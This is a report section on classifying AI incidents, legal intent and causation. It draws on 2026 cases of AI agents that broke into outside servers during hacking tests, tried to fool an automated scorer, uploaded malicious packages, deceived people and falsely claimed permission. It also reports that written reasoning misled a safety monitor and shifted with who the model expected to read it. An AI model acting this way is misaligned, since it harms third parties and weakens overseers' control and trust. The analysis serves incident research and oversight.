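*A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, by Pittaras and McGregor, proposes a taxonomy that leaves out human intent. The taxonomy, called Goals, Methods and Failures, covers what a system was for, how it worked and what went wrong technically. Coders can assign several causes to an incident, and they mark each one as "known" or "potential" and attach the passage that supports it. When the researchers tried the taxonomy on about 12 percent of the database, roughly half of the labels were "potential" because news reports contain little technical detail.

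In the worked example for *GMF*, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them". The entry records the goal as translation and the failures as biased and limited training data. Those labels could help an engineer improve the translator, but they omit the officers who acted on an unchecked translation. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists no field for what any person wanted. "Goal" there means an application such as face recognition or a chatbot, so the aim of cheating on a test would not fit either.

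The codebook by Allmendinger and colleagues gives the most detail about the people involved. They used it to label 9,001 incidents from three databases. Coders name the deployer, the provider and the supplier of whichever component failed. They then decide whether the harm came from the system's intended use or from misuse and, for misuse, whether the deployer, a user or a third party was responsible. They must support each label with a word-for-word quotation from the source.

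This works well for PocketOS. The company was using a coding agent for coding, so the harm arose within the intended purpose, and the codebook gives "an agent deleting files" as an example of a system failing at its task. The Claude espionage campaign is clearly misuse, but it is less clear whether the attackers count as deployers or third parties. One rule makes them deployers because they ran the system for an organised operation, but "third party" also covers an attacker acting through a system.

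Two categories in the codebook could apply to the Hugging Face incident, but coders may choose only one. The first is for a system acting against its operators' intent "in pursuit of an objective", which covers both the operators' goal and the system's. The second is for harm from several agents interacting. The first rule for close calls separates harm that a person deliberately caused from harm by a system "misbehaving on its own". This rule would again place the agents' actions in the latter group and leave out OpenAI's decisions.

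### What the law requires companies to report

A company with a legal duty to report incidents has to decide whether its case meets the legal definition, whereas a database can leave a field blank. Sidhu and colleagues compare the main legal definitions. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a listed harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition doesn't depend on anyone's intent. Companies must report disrupted infrastructure within two days, a death within ten and the other harms within fifteen. Investigators who had months to study the Hugging Face case still disagree about what the agents were trying to do, so a reporting duty that depended on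 motive could hardly work within those deadlines.

California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, defines a "critical safety incident" in four ways. Three of them turn on results:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or takes them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
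- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury

The fourth clause comes closer to intent. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer "to subvert" the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, whether or not harm follows. The words "to subvert" seem to require a judgment about the model's purpose in deceiving. None of the four clauses requires a finding about what any human wanted. New York's RAISE Act has adopted the same definition.

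The Hugging Face case might meet the fourth clause. SB 53 excludes tests designed to elicit deceptive behaviour, but ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking. According to METR, agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, which might count as deceiving the developer. A regulator would still have to find that catastrophic risk had increased.

Researchers have also proposed reporting systems that let people report an incident without first finding out what anyone meant to do. For example, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses an "effects-based" definition of an incident.

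### Why coders agree on an unclear field

A June 2026 test seems to show that the MIT intent field is clearer than the double coding suggests, since coders should disagree about an unclear field. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified ten incidents under five taxonomies, then discussed their differences and agreed on consensus labels. Eight language models classified the same incidents. On the causal taxonomy, all eight agreed with the consensus more often than the reviewers had agreed with each other before their discussion. The causal taxonomy was also the easiest of the five for the models.

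That result is weaker evidence than it looks because the causal score pools entity, intent and timing, and counts exact matches without correcting for chance. Timing is nearly always "post-deployment". Two coders who picked labels at random, in the proportions found in the 988 database entries, would match on about 94 percent of timing labels, 58 percent of entity labels and 50 percent of intent labels, or 67 percent overall. The proportions would be somewhat different in the pilot, whose ten incidents were chosen to cover all seven MIT risk domains, but a pooled score could still be high even if agreement on intent were poor.

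The comparison also favours the models, because a consensus label corrects some of each reviewer's mistakes and is therefore easier to agree with than a single reviewer's first attempt. With only ten incidents, the MIT AI Risk Initiative itself treats differences of one or two as noise.

Even in a larger test, coders can agree because they share a habit rather than because the definitions are clear. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a study of failures in AI systems, an outside engineer sorted 20 incidents into six classes and matched the author's labels every time, but flagged four of the incidents as ambiguous. In one, Amazon's Alexa had become slow and the company took 11 days to undo the change, which could count as a fault in serving the model or as a gap in monitoring. Both coders classed it as a serving fault. *Evaluation Blindness* presents the full agreement as strong evidence that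 the classes are unambiguous, but in the borderline cases the definitions allowed two answers and both coders happened to choose the same one.

The same could easily happen with "whose goal?". If every coder infers intent from the company's public statement, they will all mark Hugging Face "unintentional" and agree perfectly. Language models may be especially prone to this because they receive identical instructions and learn from much the same text.

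The pilot's method would not catch this problem either. The researchers rewrote the instructions when models scored well below the human baseline, as they did for the EU AI Act's risk levels, on which four of the eight models did worse than chance. Five clarifications brought the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, up to the reviewers' level. Models already scored well on the causal fields, so the researchers had no reason to add a rule about whose goal counts.

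### What simple fields are good for

The best argument for these fields is that they take little work to fill in. CSET has two people annotate each incident, and by September 2024 the database held CSET labels for 214 incidents, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the MIT tracker covers 1,600. Mylius's tool needed only two requests to a language model per incident. Researchers can run it again whenever a taxonomy changes, or apply one taxonomy to databases that used different ones, which would take human coders months.

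Automated coding makes mistakes, but readers can detect some of them. Mylius estimated from spot checks that about 20 percent of incidents had a harm-severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The tool stores a short justification for every label, which readers can check. Human coders are an imperfect standard too, because they disagree with each other. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On injuries involving autonomous vehicles, pairs of humans averaged 0.56, and human-model pairs averaged 0.69. There were too few pairs to establish that the model was better, but nothing suggests that it was much worse.

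Labeling every incident lets people look for trends. By November 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative was reporting that about half of all incidents were intentional, and its timeline shows that share rising, along with the share involving fraud and manipulation. Voluntary reporting skews the figures, and the tracker's own pages describe them as indicative. The labels don't specify whose goal counts, but this matters little for fraud, since any sensible coder will judge a voice-cloning scam by the scammer's goal. A government that wants to know whether deliberate misuse is growing is probably better served by rough labels on 1,600 cases than by careful labels on 214.

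The shortcut fails for agent incidents because the user's goal and the agent's can differ. One such case among 1,600 barely changes the totals, however it is coded. If these cases become common, the coder's unstated choice of whose goal to use will produce misleading trends. Coding the same events by the user's goal would show a sharp rise in accidents, while coding them by the agent's goal would show a sharp rise in intentional harm.

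## Can an AI agent act with intent?

A coder needs to identify only a goal and an expected outcome to mark the Hugging Face break-in "AI, intentional". A criminal court would require a state of mind, and it is far from obvious that software has one. Some scholars hold that current AI systems have no intentions in the legal sense. Others reply that courts can't observe a human defendant's intentions either, so they infer them from conduct and could do the same for an AI agent.

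### Two positions

In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) take the sceptical view. They apply criminology to the incidents of 2026 but don't call the agents criminal, because "crime" implies intent and culpability, which they think these systems lack. They prefer "deviant", which means only that an agent departed from a rule held by someone, such as a user, a developer or the owner of the system it entered. When they write that an agent "believed" something, they mean that its written reasoning contained the claim.

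This position requires no theory of consciousness, and it allows that software can be the source of an action. But anyone who holds it must accept one claim about minds, that current systems lack whatever intent requires.

Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that this kind of denial misunderstands the law. They see legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility, which has never been simply a description of someone's mental state. On their account, judges look for structured conduct that persists through obstacles and adapts to them, and AI agents now behave in that way. They describe a functional intent, which is inferred from how behaviour changes with goals and evidence and involves no claim about inner experience. One can hold this view without believing that software is conscious, has moral standing or should be a legal person, as long as one accepts that the law can attribute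 intent without requiring any of these.

Neither camp wants to put software on trial, and Gervais and Nay would attribute an agent's conduct to the people and companies behind it. The camps disagree about whether conduct is only evidence of intent or can itself count as intent.

Gervais and Nay's argument works better for contracts than for crimes. One of their main examples is *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case in which a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because of what his words and behaviour had reasonably conveyed, regardless of what he privately thought. In a criminal trial, the defendant's private thoughts usually matter, and conduct is evidence of them. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, describes how English judges tried a more objective rule. In *DPP v Smith* (1961), they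 held that a person intends the natural consequences of an act, judged by what a reasonable person would have foreseen. The rule did not last, partly because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter, and English courts went back to considering what the defendant had foreseen.

Gervais and Nay rely heavily on the fact that courts convict companies, which have no minds. But courts usually convict a company by attributing its employees' state of mind to it. When an AI agent picks a harmful course of action that no human chose, there may be no such state of mind to attribute.

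Ashton takes a position between the two, assuming that intent requires certain abilities but not a human brain. An agent must be able to choose between actions, predict their results from its own model of cause and effect, and prefer some results to others. A thermostat probably lacks these abilities, but a language model running as an agent might have them, which raises the question of how to test for intent.

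### Would the agent still do it?

The formal definitions of intent start from the idea that people intend an outcome if it is their reason for acting. If they would have chosen a different act had the outcome been certain to happen whatever they did, then they intended it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, built this idea into a mathematical model of cause and effect. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refined it and applied it to machine-learning systems.

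In symbols, let *a* be the act, *a′* an alternative and *o* the outcome. EU stands for expected utility, which is how much the agent values each possible result, weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is. The agent intended *o* if there is some alternative for which

EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with *o* assured)

In words, once *o* is certain, the alternative is at least as good as the act.

Suppose an AI agent is taking a hacking test that it can't pass honestly, and the answers are on another company's server. The agent values passing at 10 and the effort of breaking in at -1, so breaking in is worth 9. Staying out means failing, which is worth 0. The break-in will also knock the company's service offline, which the agent considers neither good nor bad.

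| What someone assures in advance | Value of staying out | Against 9 for breaking in | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent passes the test | 10 | Better | End |
| The agent has the answers | 10, because it can now pass | Better | Means |
| The company's service goes offline | 0 | Worse | Side effect |

The agent intended to pass and to get the answers. It did not intend the outage, because it would have had just as much reason to break in if something else had caused the outage.

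English courts also treat the means to an end as intended. Ashton cites a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official. An outcome also doesn't have to be likely to be intended. An assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss still intends the death if he hits. Similarly, an agent that tries to get into a server intends the intrusion if it succeeds, even if it estimates its chance of success at 2 percent.

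Investigators could apply this test to the disagreement over Hugging Face, where OpenAI thinks the agents were trying to get the evaluation's solutions and METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. They could give the agents valid flags at the start and see whether the attack still happens. On METR's account, the incident came close to that experiment, since agents could already generate any flag and broke in anyway. If so, the goal of getting flags is not enough to explain the attack, but the goal of getting a flag past the scorer might be.

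The test is harder to apply when an agent has several reasons. Ward and colleagues describe a woman who gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, but who wouldn't give if her donation brought only one of these. Under the definition, she intends the smallest set of outcomes that would leave her no reason to give if they were all guaranteed whether or not she gave. That set doesn't include the charity's newsletter, which she also receives.

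A more serious difficulty is that the answer depends on how the modeler describes the case. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a version of the trolley problem in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the modeler treats "the trolley hits the man" and "the man dies" as separate events, the bystander intended the collision but not the death. If the modeler combines them into one event, "the man dies, which stops the trolley", the bystander intended to kill him.

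With a break-in, too, two analysts can do the mathematics correctly and disagree about what the agent intended. One who separates "the agent reads the files" from "the company loses control of its data" will find that the agent intended only the reading, while one who records both as "data breach" will find that it intended the breach.

The reasons we find also depend on which alternative we compare the break-in with. Comparing it with giving up shows the agent's reasons for attacking anyone, while comparing it with an attack on a different company shows only its reasons for choosing this one.

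### Side effects that the agent foresaw

If people were to blame only for the harms they wanted, wrongdoers could escape blame for harms they merely foresaw. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) uses an example from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. Someone puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. The bomber would be just as happy if the passengers survived, so their deaths are a side effect under the what-if test, but the bomber knows that they will almost certainly die.

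Lawyers call this oblique intent, and in England it can be enough for murder. A jury may find oblique intent only if it is sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain and that the defendant realized this. The Model Penal Code's "knowingly" is roughly the same idea.

Ashton turns it into a formula. Let *s* be the side effect and *C* a threshold between 0 and 1. An agent that does *a* in order to bring about *o* obliquely intends *s* if, by its own estimate, either of these holds:

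- P(*s*, given *a*) > *C*
- P(*s*, given *a* and *o*) > *C*

The lower condition covers bombs that probably won't explode. If a bomb has a 1.5 percent chance of exploding, the passengers will most likely live, so the upper condition fails. But the lower condition holds, because in any world where the bomber collects the insurance, the plane has exploded and the passengers are dead.

If the agent in the hacking test was nearly sure that a successful break-in would take the service offline, it obliquely intended the outage. If it put the chance at 30 percent, it was at most reckless. The formula sets no exact threshold between the two, because "practically certain" has no agreed number. Ashton notes that the formula also counts trivial consequences as obliquely intended, such as the bomber not going shopping that day.

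Oblique intent may matter more for AI agents than direct intent. Ashton expects algorithms to do harm mostly as a by-product of pursuing something else, and the 2026 break-ins during tests fit that expectation. The definition is also easier to use in one respect, because investigators need to know what the agent believed but not how much it valued anything. Ashton was hopeful that they could learn what it believed, since an expert with access to an algorithm can inspect it, which a court can't do with a human defendant's mind.

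### Inferring intent from behaviour

Inspecting a language model's beliefs has proved difficult, so Ward and colleagues propose a version of the test that uses only behaviour. An experimenter changes the situation so that the outcome is already guaranteed, then observes whether the agent acts differently. If the agent does, that is evidence that it intended the outcome.

They apply this to CoinRun, a video game in which the player should collect a coin. In one experiment, researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put a coin directly in front of the agent, it still carried on to the right-hand end. Getting the coin made no difference to what the agent did, so that had not been its aim, although anyone watching the original levels would have thought it was.

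Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. A user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call an ambulance and not to treat himself. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 said yes to the aspirin. By the behavioural test, GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get him medical help.

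Another of their examples shows how hard the results can be to interpret. They asked GPT-4 to translate a French text that contained instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did. When they repeated the request with an added sentence in which the user claimed to know already how to make C-4, it refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach someone to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations, both of which fit the behaviour. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with explosives until the word "C-4" appeared, in which case the edit changed what it believed and the test's result is wrong. Or it may have made the connection all along, and the explicit mention led it to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. In that case the edit changed what it was trying to do, and the result may be right.

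They prove that the behavioural test matches the one based on beliefs and values, but only for an agent that makes the best possible choice in every altered situation and changes its behaviour only when it has something to gain. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether language models come close enough to that.

### What Anthropic's models took to be real

Anthropic faced the same ambiguity with much more at stake. By the time it withdrew its July claim that the models had mistaken real organisations for simulated ones, its researchers had studied three of the four incidents in depth. Besides reading the transcripts, Anthropic used four methods:

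- **Outputs in isolation.** Researchers took the results that the model had received from its tools and showed them one at a time to a fresh copy of the same model, which had to judge whether each came from a real system.
- **Resampling.** They restarted the model from a chosen point in the transcript, often after editing the evidence in front of it, and counted how often it took the same action.
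- **Follow-up questions.** They paused the transcript and asked the model about its situation.
- **Activations.** These are the numbers inside the network while it processes text. One tool translates them into sentences, although it sometimes makes things up.

| Method | Claude Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs in isolation | Fresh copies judged 79% real; in the run, the model's reasoning clearly did so for 1% of actions | 66% real, against 31% in the run | Not reported; its reasoning already called the target real |
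| Resampling | Signs of a real target raised mentions of that possibility from about 11% to 88%; about 45% went on acting outside the test either way | 5.5% stopped; none did when the company's name was made up | About 69% acted against the company; 67% with proof that it was an established business, 23% with a "no access" banner |
| Follow-up questions | Acknowledged possible real harm in up to 88% of answers early on, and in almost none when it published its package | Conceded some bias every time | 89% called the company real; 75% claimed to have permission |
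| Activations | Hints of "this is real" at 44 of 234 actions where the reasoning referred to a simulation | Signs of rationalising at one point | None reported |

The comparison behind the 79 percent figure is not quite fair to Mythos 5. The fresh copies saw each result without the earlier context, which included Anthropic's false statement that there was no internet access. That statement could have changed how Mythos 5 interpreted the results, so the gap may come partly from bias and partly from misplaced trust in the instructions.

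Resampling largely avoids this problem because the prompt stays the same and only the later evidence changes. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from just before it committed to uploading a malicious package and added signs that the target was real, such as genuine certificate details. In its reasoning, the model then mentioned far more often that the target might be real, but its actions barely changed. In one rerun, it wrote that this looked like the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was proceeding regardless.

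When researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22 percent of re-runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. This counts against the idea that it wanted to harm real systems, since an attacker who wanted real victims would not stop on learning that they were real. It also counts against oblique intent, which requires near-certainty. Carrying on when harm is possible but stopping when it is certain is closest to recklessness.

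However, part of the effect may come from where the line appeared. In a separate experiment, a reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped 90 percent of re-runs when it was the last item in the transcript, but only 40 percent when three more turns followed it. So Mythos 5 might have drifted back towards the upload if the re-runs had been longer.

For the internal research model, Anthropic also ran something close to the what-if test. Researchers changed the instructions so that the model could end a broken task without a penalty if it gave a valid reason. Starting from the point where its original target had shut down, the model ended the task this way within four turns every time. Once it had an acceptable way to finish, it no longer tended to break into other systems, which suggests that the break-ins were only a means of completing the task.

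Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It thought the real company was part of the exercise, so proof that the business was genuine made no difference. But a banner forbidding access cut its activity by two-thirds, and a firm note from the operator ended it. In the Model Penal Code's terms, it is easier to argue that Opus 4.7 entered the system on purpose than that it knew it lacked permission. When researchers asked who had given it permission, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. It may have known this all along, or the pointed question may have prompted the answer.

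To see whether newer models would behave the same way, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person, in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The wide gap between Mythos 5 and the other two probably reflects a real difference between the models. The individual rates are less reliable, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Whenever a model did serious harm, it also described the situation in its reasoning as at least partly fake. This time it was correct, so the exercise can't show what the same models would do if they mistook a real situation for a fake one.

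### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

Several of the later experiments show why it was a mistake for Anthropic's first explanation to rely on an AI agent's written reasoning. Such reasoning looks like a confession because it includes a reason for nearly every step.

Mythos 5 described its beliefs differently depending on who it expected to read the answer. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers to an ordinary follow-up question, and in 27 percent when researchers described the answer as a private note that operators would not see. It also contradicted itself. In some answers it allowed a small chance of real harm, such as 10 percent. When researchers asked why it was continuing despite that chance, it switched 56 percent of the time to claiming that everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or cut back in only 7 percent of cases.

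Reasoning of this kind can also mislead other software. Anthropic uses a language model to check transcripts for dangerous behaviour. This monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions when given the full Mythos 5 transcript, but about half when researchers removed the written reasoning and left only the actions and their results. The explanations had led the monitor to classify the actions as if nothing real was at risk.

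Training can make written reasoning even less informative. Lemieux and Abouzeid point to experiments in which penalising a model's visible reasoning made it harder to monitor. A model trained this way could learn to stop mentioning a shortcut while still taking it, and an investigator who had only the reasoning might conclude that the model had become more honest.

The written reasoning still has some value. Researchers inserted a sentence into the internal research model's reasoning at the point where it had originally stopped its attack. The model stopped in every re-run when the sentence stated that the target was real, and never stopped when it stated that the internet was simulated. So written reasoning can affect what a model does next, even if it is an incomplete record of what came before. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods,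 because researchers have the most experience in interpreting them.

Courts don't take a defendant's word as final either. Ashton quotes the trial judge in *R v Moloney*, an English murder case, who told jurors that because they could not look inside a man's head, they had to decide what he intended from what he did, what he said and all the circumstances. The experiments above are a reason to give more weight to what an AI agent did.

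### From a tendency to a state of mind

Resampling measures what a model tends to do when it is re-run many times from a given point, while a court asks what one defendant had in mind on one occasion. The answers can differ greatly. The internal research model stopped during the incident but rarely did so in the re-runs, so someone judging the incident would credit it with restraint, while someone deciding whether to release it would worry about the re-runs.

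Anthropic could put Mythos 5 back in the same situation many times and change one fact, which no court can do with a human defendant. The results are good evidence of indifference, because signs that its victims might be real had little effect on what Mythos 5 did. The re-runs cannot establish that it consciously disregarded the risk, as legal recklessness requires, because a system could register a risk, write about it and carry on without being conscious of anything.

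Gervais and Nay think a court could treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional or reckless for a particular legal purpose even though the agent lacks consciousness. Lemieux and Abouzeid could accept all of Anthropic's figures and still refuse to treat the conduct that way, because they take Anthropic's term "recklessness" to name a pattern in behaviour rather than a trait. More experiments of this kind won't settle the disagreement, because it is about what the law should require.

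Better access to a model may not settle the question of intent either. Ashton expected that people would be able to inspect an algorithm's judgments about the consequences of its actions. Anthropic's researchers had the model, the transcripts and tools for reading its activations, but they still sometimes disagreed about questions such as what it means for a model to hold a belief.

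## Who caused the harm when several parties contributed?

Even if investigators agreed on what everyone in the boiler firm's case had in mind, they would still have to work out whose conduct led to the customer's illness. A manager with a grudge may set out to destroy the customer list and find that someone else has already wiped it, and a manager who only wants to tidy the list may destroy it by accident.

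Lawyers usually analyze causation in two stages. A court first asks which acts contributed to the harm, then which of those acts were close or foreseeable enough to justify liability. This report calls the first stage factual cause and the second legal cause. John Gardner's entry on the subject in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them "cause-in-fact" and "proximate cause".

### The but-for test

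The usual test of factual cause is whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, traces the idea to David Hume and calls it perhaps the most widely used test in tort cases.

The but-for test works well for a simplified version of the PocketOS deletion. The loss required three things: the agent's delete command, a credential broad enough for the cloud host to accept it, and backups stored in the same volume as the live database. Each is a but-for cause because, without it, the car rental firms would probably have had their bookings on Saturday morning.

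The but-for test fails when a harm has more causes than it needed, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose the boiler firm sets its CRM so that a bulk deletion needs approval from two of three people, and the owner, the office manager and the bookkeeper all click "approve". If any one of them had refused, the deletion would still have gone ahead. The test therefore implies that none of the three approvals caused the deletion, even though it needed two of them.

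About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If the attack would have succeeded even if any one of them had been missing, then none of them was a but-for cause of the break-in. The editors of the AI Incident Database face the same problem because they use a but-for test. If two companies' agents each leaked the same file, an editor who applied the test strictly would implicate neither.

The but-for test also goes wrong in cases of preemption, where one cause produces the harm before another can. Suppose the CRM's agent deletes a customer's record at 9:00, and an old clean-up script set to delete the same record runs at 9:05 and finds nothing. The agent caused the loss, but it fails the test because the script would have deleted the record anyway.

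AI agents also pose a practical difficulty, because the same model may act differently when run again. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) rejects the claim that this unpredictability makes legal causation impossible to establish. It compares the problem to medical malpractice, where courts have long had to decide whether a treatment made a difference to a patient who might not have recovered anyway.

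Investigators of AI agents have an advantage over people who accuse a doctor of causing harm, because they can repeat the event. In Anthropic's re-runs of Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company, a banner forbidding access cut the attacks by about two-thirds. If such a banner never provokes an attack, its absence was probably a but-for cause of the original attack, though nobody can be certain about that run.

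### Sufficient sets

The best-known alternative in legal theory is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described it, and Richard Wright developed it in several articles, including Wright (2001). Under this test, an event is a cause of a harm if it belongs to a set of actual events that together were enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without it.

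This solves the problem of the three approvals. The owner's and manager's approvals together were enough for the deletion, but the manager's alone was not, so the owner's approval is a cause. The same argument works for the other two approvals.

The script is a harder case. The set "the script was programmed to delete this record, and it ran" looks sufficient for the loss of the record, but it would not be sufficient if the script had never run. That would make the script a cause, even though it found nothing to delete.

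Wright discussed a similar puzzle, in which a woman drinks poisoned tea but dies from a gunshot before the poison can work. He answered that the poison is a cause only if she was alive when it took effect. Likewise, the script would be a cause only if the record still existed at 9:05. Halpern doesn't think this fixes the test. Drinking the poison guarantees that she ends up dead, whether the poison or something else kills her first, so the set already looks sufficient without the extra condition. He also doubts that there is a natural place to stop adding conditions, since the set might then also need to include the fact that nobody gave her an antidote. In his view, the test lacks the definition of "sufficient" that it needs.

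### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Halpern has an interest in this dispute, since he and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a rival definition. Under theirs, an investigator first writes down a model of the events, consisting of variables and an equation for how each one depends on the others. A model of the 9:00 deletion might contain these variables, each equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

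- *A*: the agent runs.
- *S*: the script runs.
- *AD*: the agent deletes the record. *AD* = *A*.
- *SD*: the script deletes the record. *SD* = 1 if *S* = 1 and *AD* = 0.
- *L*: the firm loses the record. *L* = 1 if *AD* = 1 or *SD* = 1.

In slightly simplified form, an event *X* is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. *X* and the outcome both happened.
2. The investigator can fix some variables off the path from *X* to the outcome, if necessary at values they did not really have, so that the outcome happens with *X* and does not happen without it. With *X* in place, the outcome must still happen if the investigator fixes only some of those variables, or returns any variables on the path to their actual values.
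3. *X* includes no irrelevant details, such as the agent running *and* the manager sneezing.

To test the agent, the investigator sets *S* to 0, as if someone had switched off the script. The firm then loses the record if the agent runs and keeps it if the agent doesn't, so the agent is a cause. To test the script, the investigator sets *A* to 0, and the loss then depends on the script. But *SD*, which is on the path from the script to the loss, was actually 0 because the script deleted nothing. When the investigator returns *SD* to 0, the record survives even though the script runs, so the script is not a cause.

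The answer depends on the model. If the investigator leaves out *AD* and *SD*, and writes only that the firm loses the record if either the agent or the script runs, both count as causes. Halpern considers this dependence on the model a strength, because people can argue openly about which model describes the events better. In his example, a drunk 18-year-old dies in a car crash. A road engineer may focus on the sharp bend, a politician on the drinking age, and a psychologist on the driver's recent break-up.

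A cloud engineer studying the PocketOS deletion might take the agent's behaviour as given and look for the cause in the credential, while an AI laboratory might do the reverse. Whatever an investigator takes as given can't be a cause in that investigator's model. Anyone who names one main cause in an incident record has already chosen what to take as given, usually without explaining the choice.

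### Degrees of responsibility

All of these tests give a yes or no answer, but some causes seem to matter more than others. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree of responsibility of a cause as

1/(1 + *k*)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that cause decisive. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five of the other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote could decide the result, so each voter has degree 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each winning vote is already decisive and has degree 1.

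In the simplified PocketOS case, the harm required the agent's command, the broad credential and the badly placed backups. Removing any one of them, with nothing else changed, would have prevented the harm, so *k* = 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

At the boiler firm, two of three approvals were enough, and all three people approved. The owner's approval would have been decisive if one of the others had refused, so *k* = 1 and the owner's degree is 1/2. The manager and the bookkeeper have the same degree.

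A court could not use these numbers directly to divide damages, because they are not shares of a whole. They add up to 3 in the PocketOS case and 1.5 in the approvals case. One person's number can also change because of what someone else did. If the bookkeeper had refused, the owner and the manager would each have had degree 1. The bookkeeper's approval halves their responsibility, even though they did the same thing in both versions. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American tort law generally doesn't reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility because another also caused the injury, and they suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure.

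AI agents raise a further problem because one model can run in many copies. Suppose, for illustration, that any ten of the 700 agents could have broken into Hugging Face. One agent would be decisive only if 690 others dropped out, so its degree of responsibility is 1/691. OpenAI's decision to restart the tests has degree 1, because there would have been no attack without it. But an investigator could treat the agents' shared tendency to join the attack as a single variable, which would also have degree 1.

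The software's degree of responsibility can rise from almost nothing to the maximum if we count models instead of copies. Counting models seems better when the copies behave alike for the same reasons. OpenAI could not have retrained one of the 700 agents without changing the others.

### What each party believed

Two people can have the same degree of responsibility even when only one of them was aware of the danger. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a measure of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should expect to have, given their beliefs before acting. It is the average of the person's degree of responsibility across all possible situations, weighted by the probability the person gives to each.

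"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" gives the example of a firing squad of ten in which only one rifle has a live bullet and none of the shooters knows which. The shooter with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. But before firing, each shooter thought there was a one in ten chance of having the live bullet, so each has degree of blame 1/10.

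Suppose someone leaves an access token in a file, knowing that the backups are in the same place as the live data. They put the chance that the token permits deletions at 10 percent and, independently, the chance that an agent will misuse it at 10 percent. If both are true, their degree of responsibility is 1. Their degree of blame is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.01. An engineer at the cloud host knows that the token permits deletions and, having seen other customers' agents misuse tokens, puts the chance of misuse at 50 percent. If the engineer leaves the token's powers unchanged, their degree of blame is 0.5.

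The degree of blame also depends on whether we calculate it from what people believed or what they should have believed. If the customer could have learned from the host's documentation that the token permitted deletions, using what the customer should have believed raises their degree of blame from 0.01 to 0.1. This choice resembles the one between recklessness and negligence. We could also use the person's beliefs after the harm, which usually produces more blame. Halpern notes that different legal theories have treated all three as relevant.

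How much OpenAI is to blame for restarting the tests therefore depends on what the people who made that decision understood, or should have understood, about the earlier warnings. How much an AI agent is to blame would be even harder to judge, since Anthropic's researchers struggled to establish what their models believed.

Blame in this sense also cannot replace a finding about intent. An attacker who expects a 2 percent chance of breaking into a server has a degree of blame of only 0.02 for the break-in, even though the attacker wants it to happen. Chockler and Halpern accept that a full account of intention would need to include motives and preferences.

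### When a later act breaks the chain

Many people count as causes of a harm under the tests of factual cause. The laboratory that trained the boiler firm's model is a but-for cause of the customer's illness, and so is whoever founded the boiler firm. Courts narrow the list partly by considering which harms were foreseeable.

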